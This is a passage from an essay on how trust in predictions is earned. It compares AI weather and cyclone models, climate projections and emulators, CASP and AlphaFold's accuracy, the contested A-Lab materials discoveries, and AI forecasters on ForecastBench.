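GraphCast and similar networks learn from past weather data, usually ERA5, instead of calculating from equations. They can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, produces ensembles. ECMWF trained its own network, AIFS, on ERA5 data for 1979–2018 and then on its more recent operational analyses (*MAUSAM*, 2025).

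ECMWF made its machine-learned model AIFS operational on 25 February 2025, with round-the-clock support, alongside its physics-based model. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS did better than the physics-based model for the vast majority of variables and lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks). A 51-member AIFS ensemble followed in July 2025, according to *Beyond Resolution* (2025). In *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026), ECMWF researchers describe a version that also forecasts ocean waves. Its wave-height errors, measured against buoy and satellite data, were about 10% smaller than those of ECMWF's operational wave forecasts.

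*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful test design for tropical cyclones. Google DeepMind researchers built a model called WeatherNext Cyclones and evaluated it with forecasters from several weather agencies. They made their design choices using storms from 2022, then left them unchanged while testing the model on storms from 2023 to 2025. For each test year, they retrained the model only on data from earlier years. They counted a forecast only when every model in the comparison had made one for the same storm and lead time. They also used forecasts from six hours earlier, because a real forecaster has to wait for the model's output.

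The new model's average error in predicting a cyclone's position five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 335 km for GenCast and 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The model has also issued public forecasts since June 2025. These are a blind test because the model made them before anyone knew the outcomes, so its developers could not have chosen a design that happened to fit the outcomes.

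Outside researchers have also scored AI weather models. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), researchers at a French public institute, a university and the insurer AXA evaluated forecasts of 41 cyclones from 2025. GenCast forecast the storm's position better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 78% of the cyclones, and FGN, a newer Google DeepMind model, did so for about 90%.

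*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares temperature forecasts over land for 2022. Three days ahead, the error (CRPS) of GenCast's operational version was 17% lower than that of ECMWF's ensemble, and the error of WeatherNext 2, which uses the FGN method, was 25% lower. A simple statistical correction that weather services routinely apply lowered the ECMWF ensemble's error by 14%. Much of the AI models' lead over the raw forecasts may therefore come from removing known biases.

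Despite these scores, AI models have not replaced physics-based systems. *AIFS* (2024) explains that the AI models start from analyses those systems produce. Models that forecast directly from observations have begun to appear, but Wessel and colleagues note that most AI models still depend on those analyses. They also say forecasting centres are only beginning to include AI models in the blends that become official forecasts.

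### Record-breaking heat

Extreme weather causes much of the damage from weather but has little effect on average forecast scores. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues therefore scored forecasts of extremes separately in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). For every land grid cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. Conditions in 2020 broke those records in 162,751 cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind.

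GraphCast and Fuxi, another AI model, beat ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast of temperature at most lead times when tested on all weather in 2020. On record-breaking events, the physics-based forecast beat every AI model at almost every lead time. The AI forecasts of record heat were generally too cool, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the temperature broke the record. The results for 2018 were similar. Zhang and colleagues attribute the AI models' weaker performance on records to a failure to extrapolate. They think the networks behave as if there were a soft ceiling near the highest value in their training data, while physical equations have no such limit.

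Wessel and colleagues think the comparison was unfair. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, so it learned to forecast the average of the plausible outcomes, like the forecast of 35 degrees in the earlier example. ECMWF's high-resolution forecast is a single run, which will sometimes reach 40. A comparison limited to days when the temperature did reach 40 will favour the single run, even if the average contains as much information.

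They have good evidence that averaging matters. The mean of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble also had much larger errors on record heat than ECMWF's single high-resolution run, and a failure to learn physics would not explain that. But averaging may not be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap at short lead times, when the plausible outcomes are closest together and averaging should add the least error.

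Comparing ensembles with ensembles avoids the problem, and the AI models did better in that comparison. In three-day forecasts of record heat in 2022, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble, and GenCast's was 21% better. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

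That result depends partly on which dataset is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues counted heat records in ERA5 and in the operational analyses from which ECMWF starts its high-resolution forecasts. They found 622,799 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analyses, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI models clearly won when forecasts were scored against the operational analyses, on which both models had been trained further. Against ERA5, the results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight Universal Time.

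The researchers also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 again beat the physics-based ensemble on records, by 10% at a lead time of 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. I give this check the most weight because neither AI model was trained directly on the station readings.

The number of records makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A single heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells for days, and a model that handles it badly will probably fail in most of them. Wessel and colleagues cover one year and one variable, so the number of independent results may be closer to the number of major heatwaves. Zhang and colleagues expect ensemble models to have some trouble with extrapolation too, because they train on the same historical data. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now testing these models.

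### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A more direct way to test extrapolation is to remove the strongest storms from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, a network trained on ERA5. They trained one version on all the data and another without any cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest on the standard scale. For other versions, they removed those storms from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific. They tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

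All versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms. An ordinary track record would not have distinguished it from the others. The versions trained without strong storms from just one ocean still showed skill in forecasting them there, apparently because they had learned from storms elsewhere.

Learning from other regions also explains the Dubai forecast. Sun and colleagues trained GraphCast further on data in which they had capped rainfall at 30 mm per 12 hours in similar storms outside Dubai, leaving the Dubai data unchanged. The retrained model still predicted the wind and pressure patterns correctly, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell from more than 50 mm to slightly above 30 mm. GraphCast's original forecast had therefore relied on heavier storms in other places rather than on extrapolation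 from Dubai's lighter rain.

GraphCast's five-day forecasts underestimated the five heaviest comparable storms of 2020–2023. The storms brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, but the forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, even though GraphCast's training data included heavier storms. The researchers attribute part of this to such networks' smoothing of small-scale detail. They did not run a physics-based model on these storms, so the result does not show that such a model would have done better.

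Chalumeau and colleagues found that the AI models FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds in the 2025 cyclones, while ECMWF's physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the analysis on average. The AI models were better than the ensemble at predicting where the winds would be strongest. An official choosing which towns to evacuate might therefore prefer the AI forecast, while an engineer who needs to know whether a roof will hold might prefer the physics-based one.

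The weakness in wind speed comes at least partly from training on coarse analyses, which underestimate cyclone winds. WeatherNext Cyclones was also trained on a database of nearly 5,000 observed storms, and it predicted intensity better than a specialised American physics-based model. This improvement came from more suitable data, and people could confirm it within a few seasons. Events without precedent anywhere are harder. Sun and colleagues estimate that a day of rain like Dubai's occurs there about once in 150 years, so collecting ten such results there would take about 1,500 years.

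### What climate scientists use instead of quick results

A climate projection estimates average weather over many years, not the weather on a particular day in 2060. These averages depend largely on how much energy the Earth absorbs and how much it sends back to space. Greenhouse gases change that balance, and scientists measure the size of the change, called radiative forcing, in watts per square metre. A projection is conditional, because it describes how the climate would respond if people emitted certain amounts of greenhouse gases.

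The first reason to believe a climate projection is physical theory. Energy is conserved, and laboratories can measure how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation. But many clouds are smaller than a model's grid cells, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas whose constants they can adjust. Theory alone does not establish how well those formulas will work in a warmer world.

Modellers therefore also check whether a model reproduces the past climate. These checks are quick, but modellers usually know the answers beforehand and may have adjusted the model to match them. Errors can also cancel out. For example, a model that exaggerates both the warming from carbon dioxide and the cooling from air pollution could match twentieth-century temperatures, then overestimate warming when countries clean up their air.

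Agreement between models is useful if they fail for different reasons. Modelling centres borrow code and formulas from one another, though, so twenty models may amount to far fewer independent ones. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues) gives an early example. Five models from the 1970s produced too much or nearly too much warming for a given forcing, probably because all five were built on the assumption that the atmosphere adjusts instantly, which leaves out the time the deep ocean takes to absorb heat. AI weather models have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues found that the models tended to get the same record-breaking events wrong, possibly because they share training data.

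The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that evaluators should ask whether a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than whether it is true or accurate in general, because every model is false in some respects. A model may be good enough to estimate global warming to within half a degree but not to plan a reservoir in one valley. Testing for "adequacy for purpose" is more demanding, because a good match with past temperatures supports a model's rainfall projections only if there is reason to think that the two depend on the same parts of the model. When the outcome is decades away, that reason has to come from understanding how the model and the climate work.

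### How past projections fared

Some climate projections are now old enough to check against observations. Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 published between 1970 and 2001. They compared each with observed global temperatures from its publication to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came earlier. Ten of the 17 were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projection and observations included zero.

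A projection can fail this test because its physics is wrong or because people emitted more or less than it assumed. To separate these, the researchers calculated how much warming each projection gave per unit of forcing:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing),

where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They calculated the same quantity from observations, using estimates of the forcing that had actually occurred. On this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

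The best-known case is the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published in 1988. It overestimated later warming by about 54%, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mainly because it assumed higher levels of methane and halocarbons than actually occurred. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an overestimate of roughly 21% per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

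The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change at all. The correction for forcing raised some scores and lowered others:

| Projection | Skill on temperature | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen, 1988, high emissions | 0.38 | 0.81 |
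| Hansen, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, low emissions | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| First report of the UN climate panel, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Mitchell's projection got the temperature almost exactly right, partly because two errors largely cancelled. It overestimated the warming per unit of forcing and left out every influence except carbon dioxide. A comparison of temperatures alone would have ranked it well above Hansen's middle scenario, which described the climate's response better. The drop for Hansen's low-emissions scenario mostly reflects a weakness in the method, which becomes unreliable when a scenario's forcing differs greatly from the actual forcing.

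The projections' average skill was 0.69 both before and after the correction, so the rise from 10 to 14 does not mean that the correction raised their skill overall. Some of the rise may reflect wider margins of error, because estimates of past forcing are uncertain.

In a 2019 post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, a co-author concludes that current models are probably getting things right "for mostly the right reasons". The evidence supports this for global temperature, but it is weaker than 17 results might suggest, because three of the projections came from one Hansen paper and two from another, and the researchers scored all of them against global temperature over overlapping decades.

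One of the evaluators, Gavin Schmidt, works at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's model, but the team published its data and code so that others could repeat the scoring.

The delay was a problem even with nearly 50 years of projections to choose from. The researchers left the UN panel's 2007 report out of their main analysis because they could not conclude much from ten years of results. They also describe almost all the models they scored as obsolete for practical use. Trust in newer models depends on knowing which parts were carried over from the old ones.

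### What climate emulators can inherit

Full climate models need a great deal of computing, so researchers train neural networks, called climate emulators, to imitate them. People can quickly check whether an emulator matches its parent model by comparing the two on simulations held back from training. The emulator inherits the parent's errors along with its strengths, and the check doesn't detect those errors because it measures only agreement with the parent, much as the chess study measured grandmasters' agreement with AlphaZero.

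The evidence supporting the parent model largely carries over to a faithful emulator, but only within the range of conditions the parent has simulated. Developers can extend that range by running the parent under new conditions and testing the emulator again, which takes computing time but doesn't require waiting decades.

Other emulators extend AI weather models, which were trained on ERA5, to much longer periods. The track record of physics-based projections does not by itself justify trusting these emulators, because that record concerns how a physics-based model responds to changes in forcing. An excellent score on five-day forecasts is little evidence that an emulator gets this response right, since carbon dioxide hardly changes in five days. The weather models that Zhang and colleagues tested also do not explicitly balance incoming and outgoing energy, so small errors could build up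 over a simulated century.

Learning from other regions may help these emulators in a warmer climate, since a future summer in Paris might resemble a past summer in Madrid. Sun and colleagues think emulators may be able to handle events that are new to a region if the training data include similar events elsewhere. The experiment with missing cyclones is a reason for caution about conditions that are new everywhere. Possible remedies are to train the networks on extreme events from physics-based simulations or to put learned components inside a model that keeps the physical equations. In both cases, the evidence about unprecedented conditions comes from the physics.

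### Whether quick results tested the physics

Weather and climate models gained trust in different ways. Forecasters could adopt AIFS after comparing scores, without knowing how the network worked. Nobody could have justified a projection of warming in 2060 that way, because the results take decades to arrive. Climate scientists therefore relied more on understanding the greenhouse effect, which they needed both to make projections and, when results arrived, to separate errors in the physics from errors in the assumed emissions.

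A defender of the original claim can reply that the physics had passed many quick tests. Laboratories measured how gases absorb radiation, and engineers use the same laws of heat and motion every day. The UK Met Office uses versions of one model for both weather and climate, so daily forecasts test many of the equations behind its projections. On this view, climate projections are a case of Nguyen's indirect calibration, in which a field gains credibility through its links to another field with visible results.

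I think the reply is largely right, but scientists still need to understand the climate. Daily forecasts test how air moves and how storms form. They hardly test how fast the deep ocean absorbs heat, because the deep ocean barely changes in five days. The five early models got that rate wrong, and even perfect forecasts would not have revealed the mistake. Scientists had to understand the climate well enough to know that the ocean mattered over decades, and then look elsewhere for evidence about it.

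The quick results supported the parts of the projection, and theory connected those parts to its conclusion. People could support a general AI's judgment about the next thirty years in the same way if they could identify the claims it depends on, test each one separately, and check that the conclusion follows from them. Good scores on unrelated short tasks would not connect to the judgment in this way.

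## Protein structures and new materials

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists need to know the shape to understand what the protein does. They can determine it by experiment, using X-rays, electron microscopes or magnetic resonance, but the work is slow and sometimes fails. A program can instead predict the shape from the amino acid sequence. To check the prediction, somebody has to do the experiment and interpret it, whereas a weather forecast can be checked by waiting for the weather.

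Structural biologists have had an independent test for predictions of protein structure since 1994. The builders of an automated laboratory that reported dozens of new inorganic materials in 2023 had no such test and relied largely on their own software to score the results. The software produced scores far faster than the protein test does, but its scores were much less reliable.

### How CASP works

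The protein test is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, which takes place every two years. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they expect to solve and publish soon.
2. The organisers release each protein's amino-acid sequence but not its structure.
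3. Research groups submit predicted structures before a deadline.
4. Once the experimental structures are available, independent assessors compare the predictions with them. Nobody may assess a category in which they are competing.
5. The organisers publish the predictions and the scores. Groups that don't describe their methods cannot speak at the conference.

AlphaFold and similar systems learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental structures. Testing them on unpublished structures matters because a test on published ones could not distinguish a structure the system predicted from one it memorized.

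In 2026 CASP's organisers released the first proteins at the end of April and planned to publish the scores in late November, so competitors waited months for results, whereas a chess engine gets them in minutes. Results are also few. In the 2024 round, CASP16, 110 groups made more than 128,000 submissions, but the assessors had only 101 experimental targets to score them against (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*). Fifty-six laboratories in 15 countries supplied those targets, which makes it hard for any one competitor to influence the answers. John Jumper of Google DeepMind, who led the development of AlphaFold 2, sits on CASP's scientific advisory board, which is a possible conflict of interest, although the board does not score the entries.

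### Scoring a predicted structure

CASP's main score for single proteins is GDT_TS, which stands for global distance test, total score. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and measures how far each residue, or amino acid in the chain, is from its true position. The score is

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4,

where P₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström of their true positions, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom. If 60% of residues are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 83.75 out of 100.

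GDT_TS is less sensitive to a few large errors than the root-mean-square error that meteorologists use. If a prediction of a 200-residue protein is perfect except for a loose tail of ten residues that is 40 Å out of place, GDT_TS falls by only five points, to 95. The root-mean-square error is √(0.05 × 40²), or about 9 Å, which would suggest that the whole prediction was poor.

If a program predicts both halves of a protein perfectly but gets the angle between them wrong, its GDT_TS score could drop to about 50. Assessors therefore sometimes score the parts separately, though 42 of the 54 units they scored for single proteins in 2024 were complete proteins. GDT_TS also uses only one backbone atom per residue, so it doesn't measure whether the side chains that stick out from the backbone are in the right place.

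When AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14 in 2020, it raised the median score for the best prediction of each target above 90. The average was only slightly lower. John Moult, CASP's co-founder and chair, called the result astonishing because it was "so close to the experimental limit," according to The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*.

Scores improved slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, although AlphaFold 3 was out by then. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that most predictions of single proteins now agree with experiment about as well as experimental error allows. In 2024 an assessor used the predictions to suggest possible corrections to three of the experimental structures. At this level of accuracy, a two-point difference between competitors may reflect errors in the experimental structures. Large proteins are still harder. The best prediction scored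 below 90 for 21 of the 54 units, and 18 of those came from proteins with at least 500 residues.

### CASP in 2026

The organisers of CASP17, the 2026 round, concentrated on problems where current methods still fail, including how antibodies attach to their targets. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took several first places at the conference in Rome, including for single proteins, complexes and immune complexes. The information came from the Tianjin centre, one of the competitors, but others can check it against the scores CASP publishes. A first place doesn't show how accurate the predictions were, since the best entry in a difficult category can still be wrong about most targets.

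CASP has a strong reputation, but its funding is less secure. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, a record of the US government grant that supported it, lists $638,990 for the 2024 fiscal year and a project end date of 31 May 2025. The 2026 round went ahead, and CASP's website still names the National Institute of General Medical Sciences as its sponsor, but that doesn't show how much money CASP has or how long it will last. Two years at the 2024 rate comes to about $12,700 per CASP16 target, which is very little for the main public evidence on a technology that biologists use every day. The figure is this low because the laboratories pay for the experiments themselves.

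### Structures that nobody will check

The AlphaFold database contains predicted structures for about 200 million protein sequences. Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the European Bioinformatics Institute have since added almost two million predicted complexes, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*. Nobody will ever determine most of these structures by experiment. A biologist who looks one up has to rely on how accurate AlphaFold has been on other proteins and on the prediction's confidence score.

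The results for other proteins come from those that laboratories chose to study and managed to solve, so they are not a random sample. People often want predictions for proteins that are hard to solve experimentally. The confidence score therefore matters because it can indicate that a particular prediction is worse than AlphaFold's average.

This score is called pLDDT, for predicted local distance difference test. The test measures how well the distances between nearby atoms in a prediction match those in the experimental structure. For each residue, AlphaFold estimates the score its prediction would get on that test, from 0 to 100. Biologists treat anything above 90 as very high confidence. Because pLDDT is not a probability, they can't check its calibration in the usual way, but they can check how large the errors are at each level of confidence.

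Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, did this by comparing predictions with published crystal structures:

| pLDDT | Median error | Residues more than 2 Å out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

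The score is informative, since errors grow steadily as confidence falls. But one in ten residues with very high confidence was more than 2 Å out of place. When experimenters determine the same protein's structure from two differently packed crystals, matching residues typically differ by only 0.3 Å.

Part of the error comes from how the researchers measured it. A slight bend in the middle of a predicted structure moves everything at the far end, while pLDDT estimates only local accuracy. When they adjusted the predictions to remove these distortions, the median difference for a whole protein fell from 1.0 Å to 0.4 Å. Pairs of crystal structures adjusted in the same way also differed by 0.4 Å. AlphaFold therefore usually gets the backbone right locally but is less reliable about how distant parts of a protein fit together.

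Side chains are a more serious problem because they often determine what a protein binds to. The researchers tested them against experimental electron density maps, which show where the electrons in a crystal are, because a published crystal structure is an interpretation of such a map and may contain mistakes. They made the 102 maps using AlphaFold predictions and without reference to the published structures, so any remaining bias would probably favour AlphaFold.

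AlphaFold's side chains differed substantially from the published structure at 20% of residues with a pLDDT above 70, and clearly conflicted with the map at 7%. For pairs of crystal structures, the figures were 6% and 2%. Of the 733 residues singled out by name in the papers that first described these proteins, AlphaFold's side chains conflicted with the map at 53, also 7%, so errors were about as common at the residues biologists cared about as elsewhere.

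Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses", and crystallographers already use them this way. An X-ray experiment loses some of the information needed to reconstruct a structure, and a good initial guess can supply it. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases in which AlphaFold's guess worked after every guess based on known structures had failed. Crystallographers find out almost immediately if a prediction is badly wrong, because it usually won't fit the data. Someone who designs a drug around an untested prediction may not discover a mistake for years.

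### Where the tests are thinner

Many proteins work only as part of a complex, and complexes are harder to predict. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* calls the problem unsolved, because the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy. In earlier rounds, the organisers told competitors how many copies of each protein a complex contained, which made the task easier than real research. In 2024 they withheld this information at first, and many groups worked it out for about 70% of the targets.

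Antibodies are especially difficult. AlphaFold relies partly on evolutionary history, because two residues that touch tend to change together over generations, but an antibody and the virus it attacks have no such shared history. In 2024, one group made impressive progress by combining AlphaFold with an older physics-based method, but its predictions still scored poorly on three of the eight targets.

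AlphaFold's confidence scores for complexes also need correction before people can read them as probabilities. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) uses a standard method called isotonic calibration, which finds how often predictions with a given score turned out to be good enough and requires only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. The corrected scores are well calibrated, but the correction has to be learned from complexes with known structures, so it may not hold for kinds of complexes that experimenters have rarely solved.

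Predictions are harder to test for proteins that move. AlphaFold usually gives one shape even when a protein switches between several. *Resurgence of magnetic resonance techniques in the era of AlphaFold* adds that AlphaFold sometimes makes proteins look too rigid, because most of its training data came from crystals. CASP has begun to include proteins with several shapes, but too few to support firm conclusions.

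Some parts of proteins are disordered, meaning they have no fixed shape. AlphaFold often gives these parts a low confidence score (pLDDT), but it also gives low scores to parts that have a definite shape it failed to find. Experiments often can't show the disordered parts. Only 36% of residues in human proteins have very high confidence, compared with 73% in the bacterium *E. coli*, and many of the low-confidence human regions are probably disordered.

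CASP has also shown that deep learning had not solved structure prediction for RNA, a molecule related to DNA, despite some researchers' claims that it had. In CASP16, which had 42 RNA targets, deep learning did no better than older methods, and both did very badly when no similar structure was available to copy. These results settled the question without any argument about how the programs worked.

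### The A-Lab's new materials

In November 2023 *Nature* published a paper on the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. The paper, originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Two more compounds, made with human help, brought the total to 43.

The researchers took their targets from the Materials Project, a database that includes compounds calculated to be stable. They chose compounds with no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the standard catalogue of known crystals. The current version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how robots mixed powders, heated them, ground up the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes.

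Crystals scatter X-rays strongly at certain angles, which depend on how their atoms are arranged, so the pattern of peaks can be used to identify a crystal. A neural network compared each measured pattern with simulated patterns for the target and for known compounds of the same elements. Another program then performed a Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the powder until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. If the target appeared to make up more than half of the powder, the A-Lab counted the attempt as a success. If not, it tried another recipe. People stepped in when the automated fit was poor.

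This feedback is very fast and may work well for choosing the next recipe. But the researchers also used it as evidence that the A-Lab had discovered new materials, which is a much stronger claim.

### What the critics found

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined all 43 compounds and concluded that none of them was new. They are chemists at Princeton and University College London. In seven of the 43, the target had made up less than half of the powder even by the A-Lab's own account. For the other 36, they counted four kinds of error, and found at least one of them in 35 cases:

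| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measurements very badly | 18 |
| The researchers fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| There is no evidence for the predicted arrangement of atoms, and a known compound has the same atoms in a disordered arrangement | 24 |
| The compound was already in the catalogue | 3 |

The most common error is to mistake a known, disordered material for the predicted, ordered one. For example, magnesium and nickel atoms might each have their own fixed positions in the predicted crystal but be scattered at random over the same positions in a known material with the same ingredients. The two can have nearly identical X-ray patterns, so a pattern that fits the prediction may fit the known material just as well.

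Mg₃NiO₄, one of the compounds made with human help, shows how chemists can tell the difference. The predicted, ordered crystal should produce extra peaks, including one near 21.1 degrees, but the measured pattern doesn't have them. The width of the crystal's repeating unit is another clue. It is 4.214 Å in magnesium oxide, 4.172 Å in nickel oxide, and in between for random mixtures of the two. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203 Å, about three quarters of the way from nickel oxide to magnesium oxide. That is the width expected for an ordinary mixture with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom, a type of material chemists have studied for years.

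Five other compounds were probably disordered materials that chemists had described in the 1980s. In another sample, which should have been Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the critics found leftover starting materials and two known compounds. The known compound closest to the target made up only 21% of the powder.

The critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they don't claim their own fits are definitive. They also didn't show that the predicted materials are impossible to make. For some samples, the ordered and disordered crystals can barely be told apart with X-rays, so the A-Lab could in principle have made something new. But because the researchers claimed a discovery, they needed to rule out the ordinary explanation, and they had not.

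### The reply and the correction

Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, had first raised his objections on social media. Gerbrand Ceder, who helped lead the A-Lab project, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the results. Chemistry World quotes him as having "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples". He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

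In *Author Correction*, which *Nature* published more than two years after the original paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) say that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirming 36 of 40 reported successes and judging the other four inconclusive, and outside reviewers checked this work. They also removed a compound that had been in the A-Lab's training data by mistake. The official result is now 36 out of 57, and the title refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". A summary line on the paper's web page still mentions 41 novel compounds.

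The critics' "none" refers to materials new to science, while the corrected paper's "36" refers to targets the A-Lab made, including disordered versions. The two sides can therefore look further apart than they are. For example, a random mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides can be a success by the paper's definition without being a discovery. The two sides still disagree about the samples where the critics thought the fit was too poor to identify anything.

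The A-Lab may still be useful, since a machine that can make a requested compound without help could save chemists a lot of work, even if someone has made the compound before. But the correction withdrew the claim of discovery, which was what had attracted attention.

### Why fast scoring failed

The A-Lab's software looked for the target and did not do enough to rule out alternatives. This problem was worse because the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds and the catalogue of known crystals is missing many of them. When the predicted structure fitted badly, the researchers sometimes replaced it with a disordered version and still counted the result as a success, which would be like changing a CASP prediction after seeing the answer.

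Peer review at *Nature* did not catch the mistake. The critics found the problems because they knew this kind of chemistry well and checked the compounds one at a time, which was possible because the A-Lab's researchers had published their X-ray patterns. A computer can check every step of a suitably written mathematical proof, but interpreting an X-ray pattern still requires someone who knows what else could have produced it.

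CASP provided much better grounds for trust than the A-Lab did, even though CASP took months to return its scores and the A-Lab took minutes. A scorer has to be independent of the people making the claim and competent enough to recognise a wrong answer that looks right. Materials scientists could test automated laboratories similarly, by giving them unlabelled powders whose contents only the testers know, including disordered compounds that resemble predicted new ones.

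## Forecasts of world events

A forecaster may have to judge how likely oil is to pass a certain price next month, and how likely a treaty is to hold for thirty years. Both forecasts depend on following the news, knowing how often similar things have happened and working out what is different this time. But the oil forecast can be checked in a month, while the treaty forecast may take thirty years. A forecaster can build a long track record on short-term questions, and people then have to decide how far to trust the same forecaster on long-term ones.

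AI systems now answer both kinds of question. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking one, built by the company FutureSearch, how likely US respiratory infections were to halve by 2040. After five minutes of research, it put the chance at 7%. One of its reasons was that the US has no routine count of colds, so even in 2040, 14 years from now, people may be unable to tell whether the number has halved.

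### Tetlock's political experts

In the late twentieth century, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists in politics to estimate the probabilities of events one, three or five years ahead, both inside and outside their own fields. According to *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), specialists struggled to forecast better in their own field than people from other fields did. They also had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past frequencies on changes of leader, changes of policy and the economy. Accuracy was lower for more distant events, and the rate of decline depended on the region, period and subject.

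Reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. The data did not support the claim, which people sometimes make, that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The results fit Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, since a specialist on one country sees few coups or changes of policy and may wait years to learn whether a forecast was right.

Later tournaments asked many people many short questions, and a small group, whom researchers call superforecasters, kept doing well. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Superforecasters are now the usual human benchmark for AI forecasters.

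### How AI forecasters compare with people

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test of AI forecasters. Every two weeks the institute releases 1,000 questions, and AI developers have 24 hours to submit probabilities. Half of the questions concern single events and half concern pairs. Dataset questions come from regularly updated records, such as counts of protests or share prices, and ask for forecasts at eight dates from seven days to ten years ahead. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where a crowd has already given a probability. Nobody knows the answers at the deadline, so this is a blind test, like CASP.

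In 2024 superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of the questions. The superforecasters clearly beat the best of the 17 language models that Karger and colleagues tested. The gap then narrowed. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) puts the Brier scores in October 2025 at 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, where lower is better. On market questions alone, the superforecasters still led by 0.039 to 0.059 in April 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the comparison.

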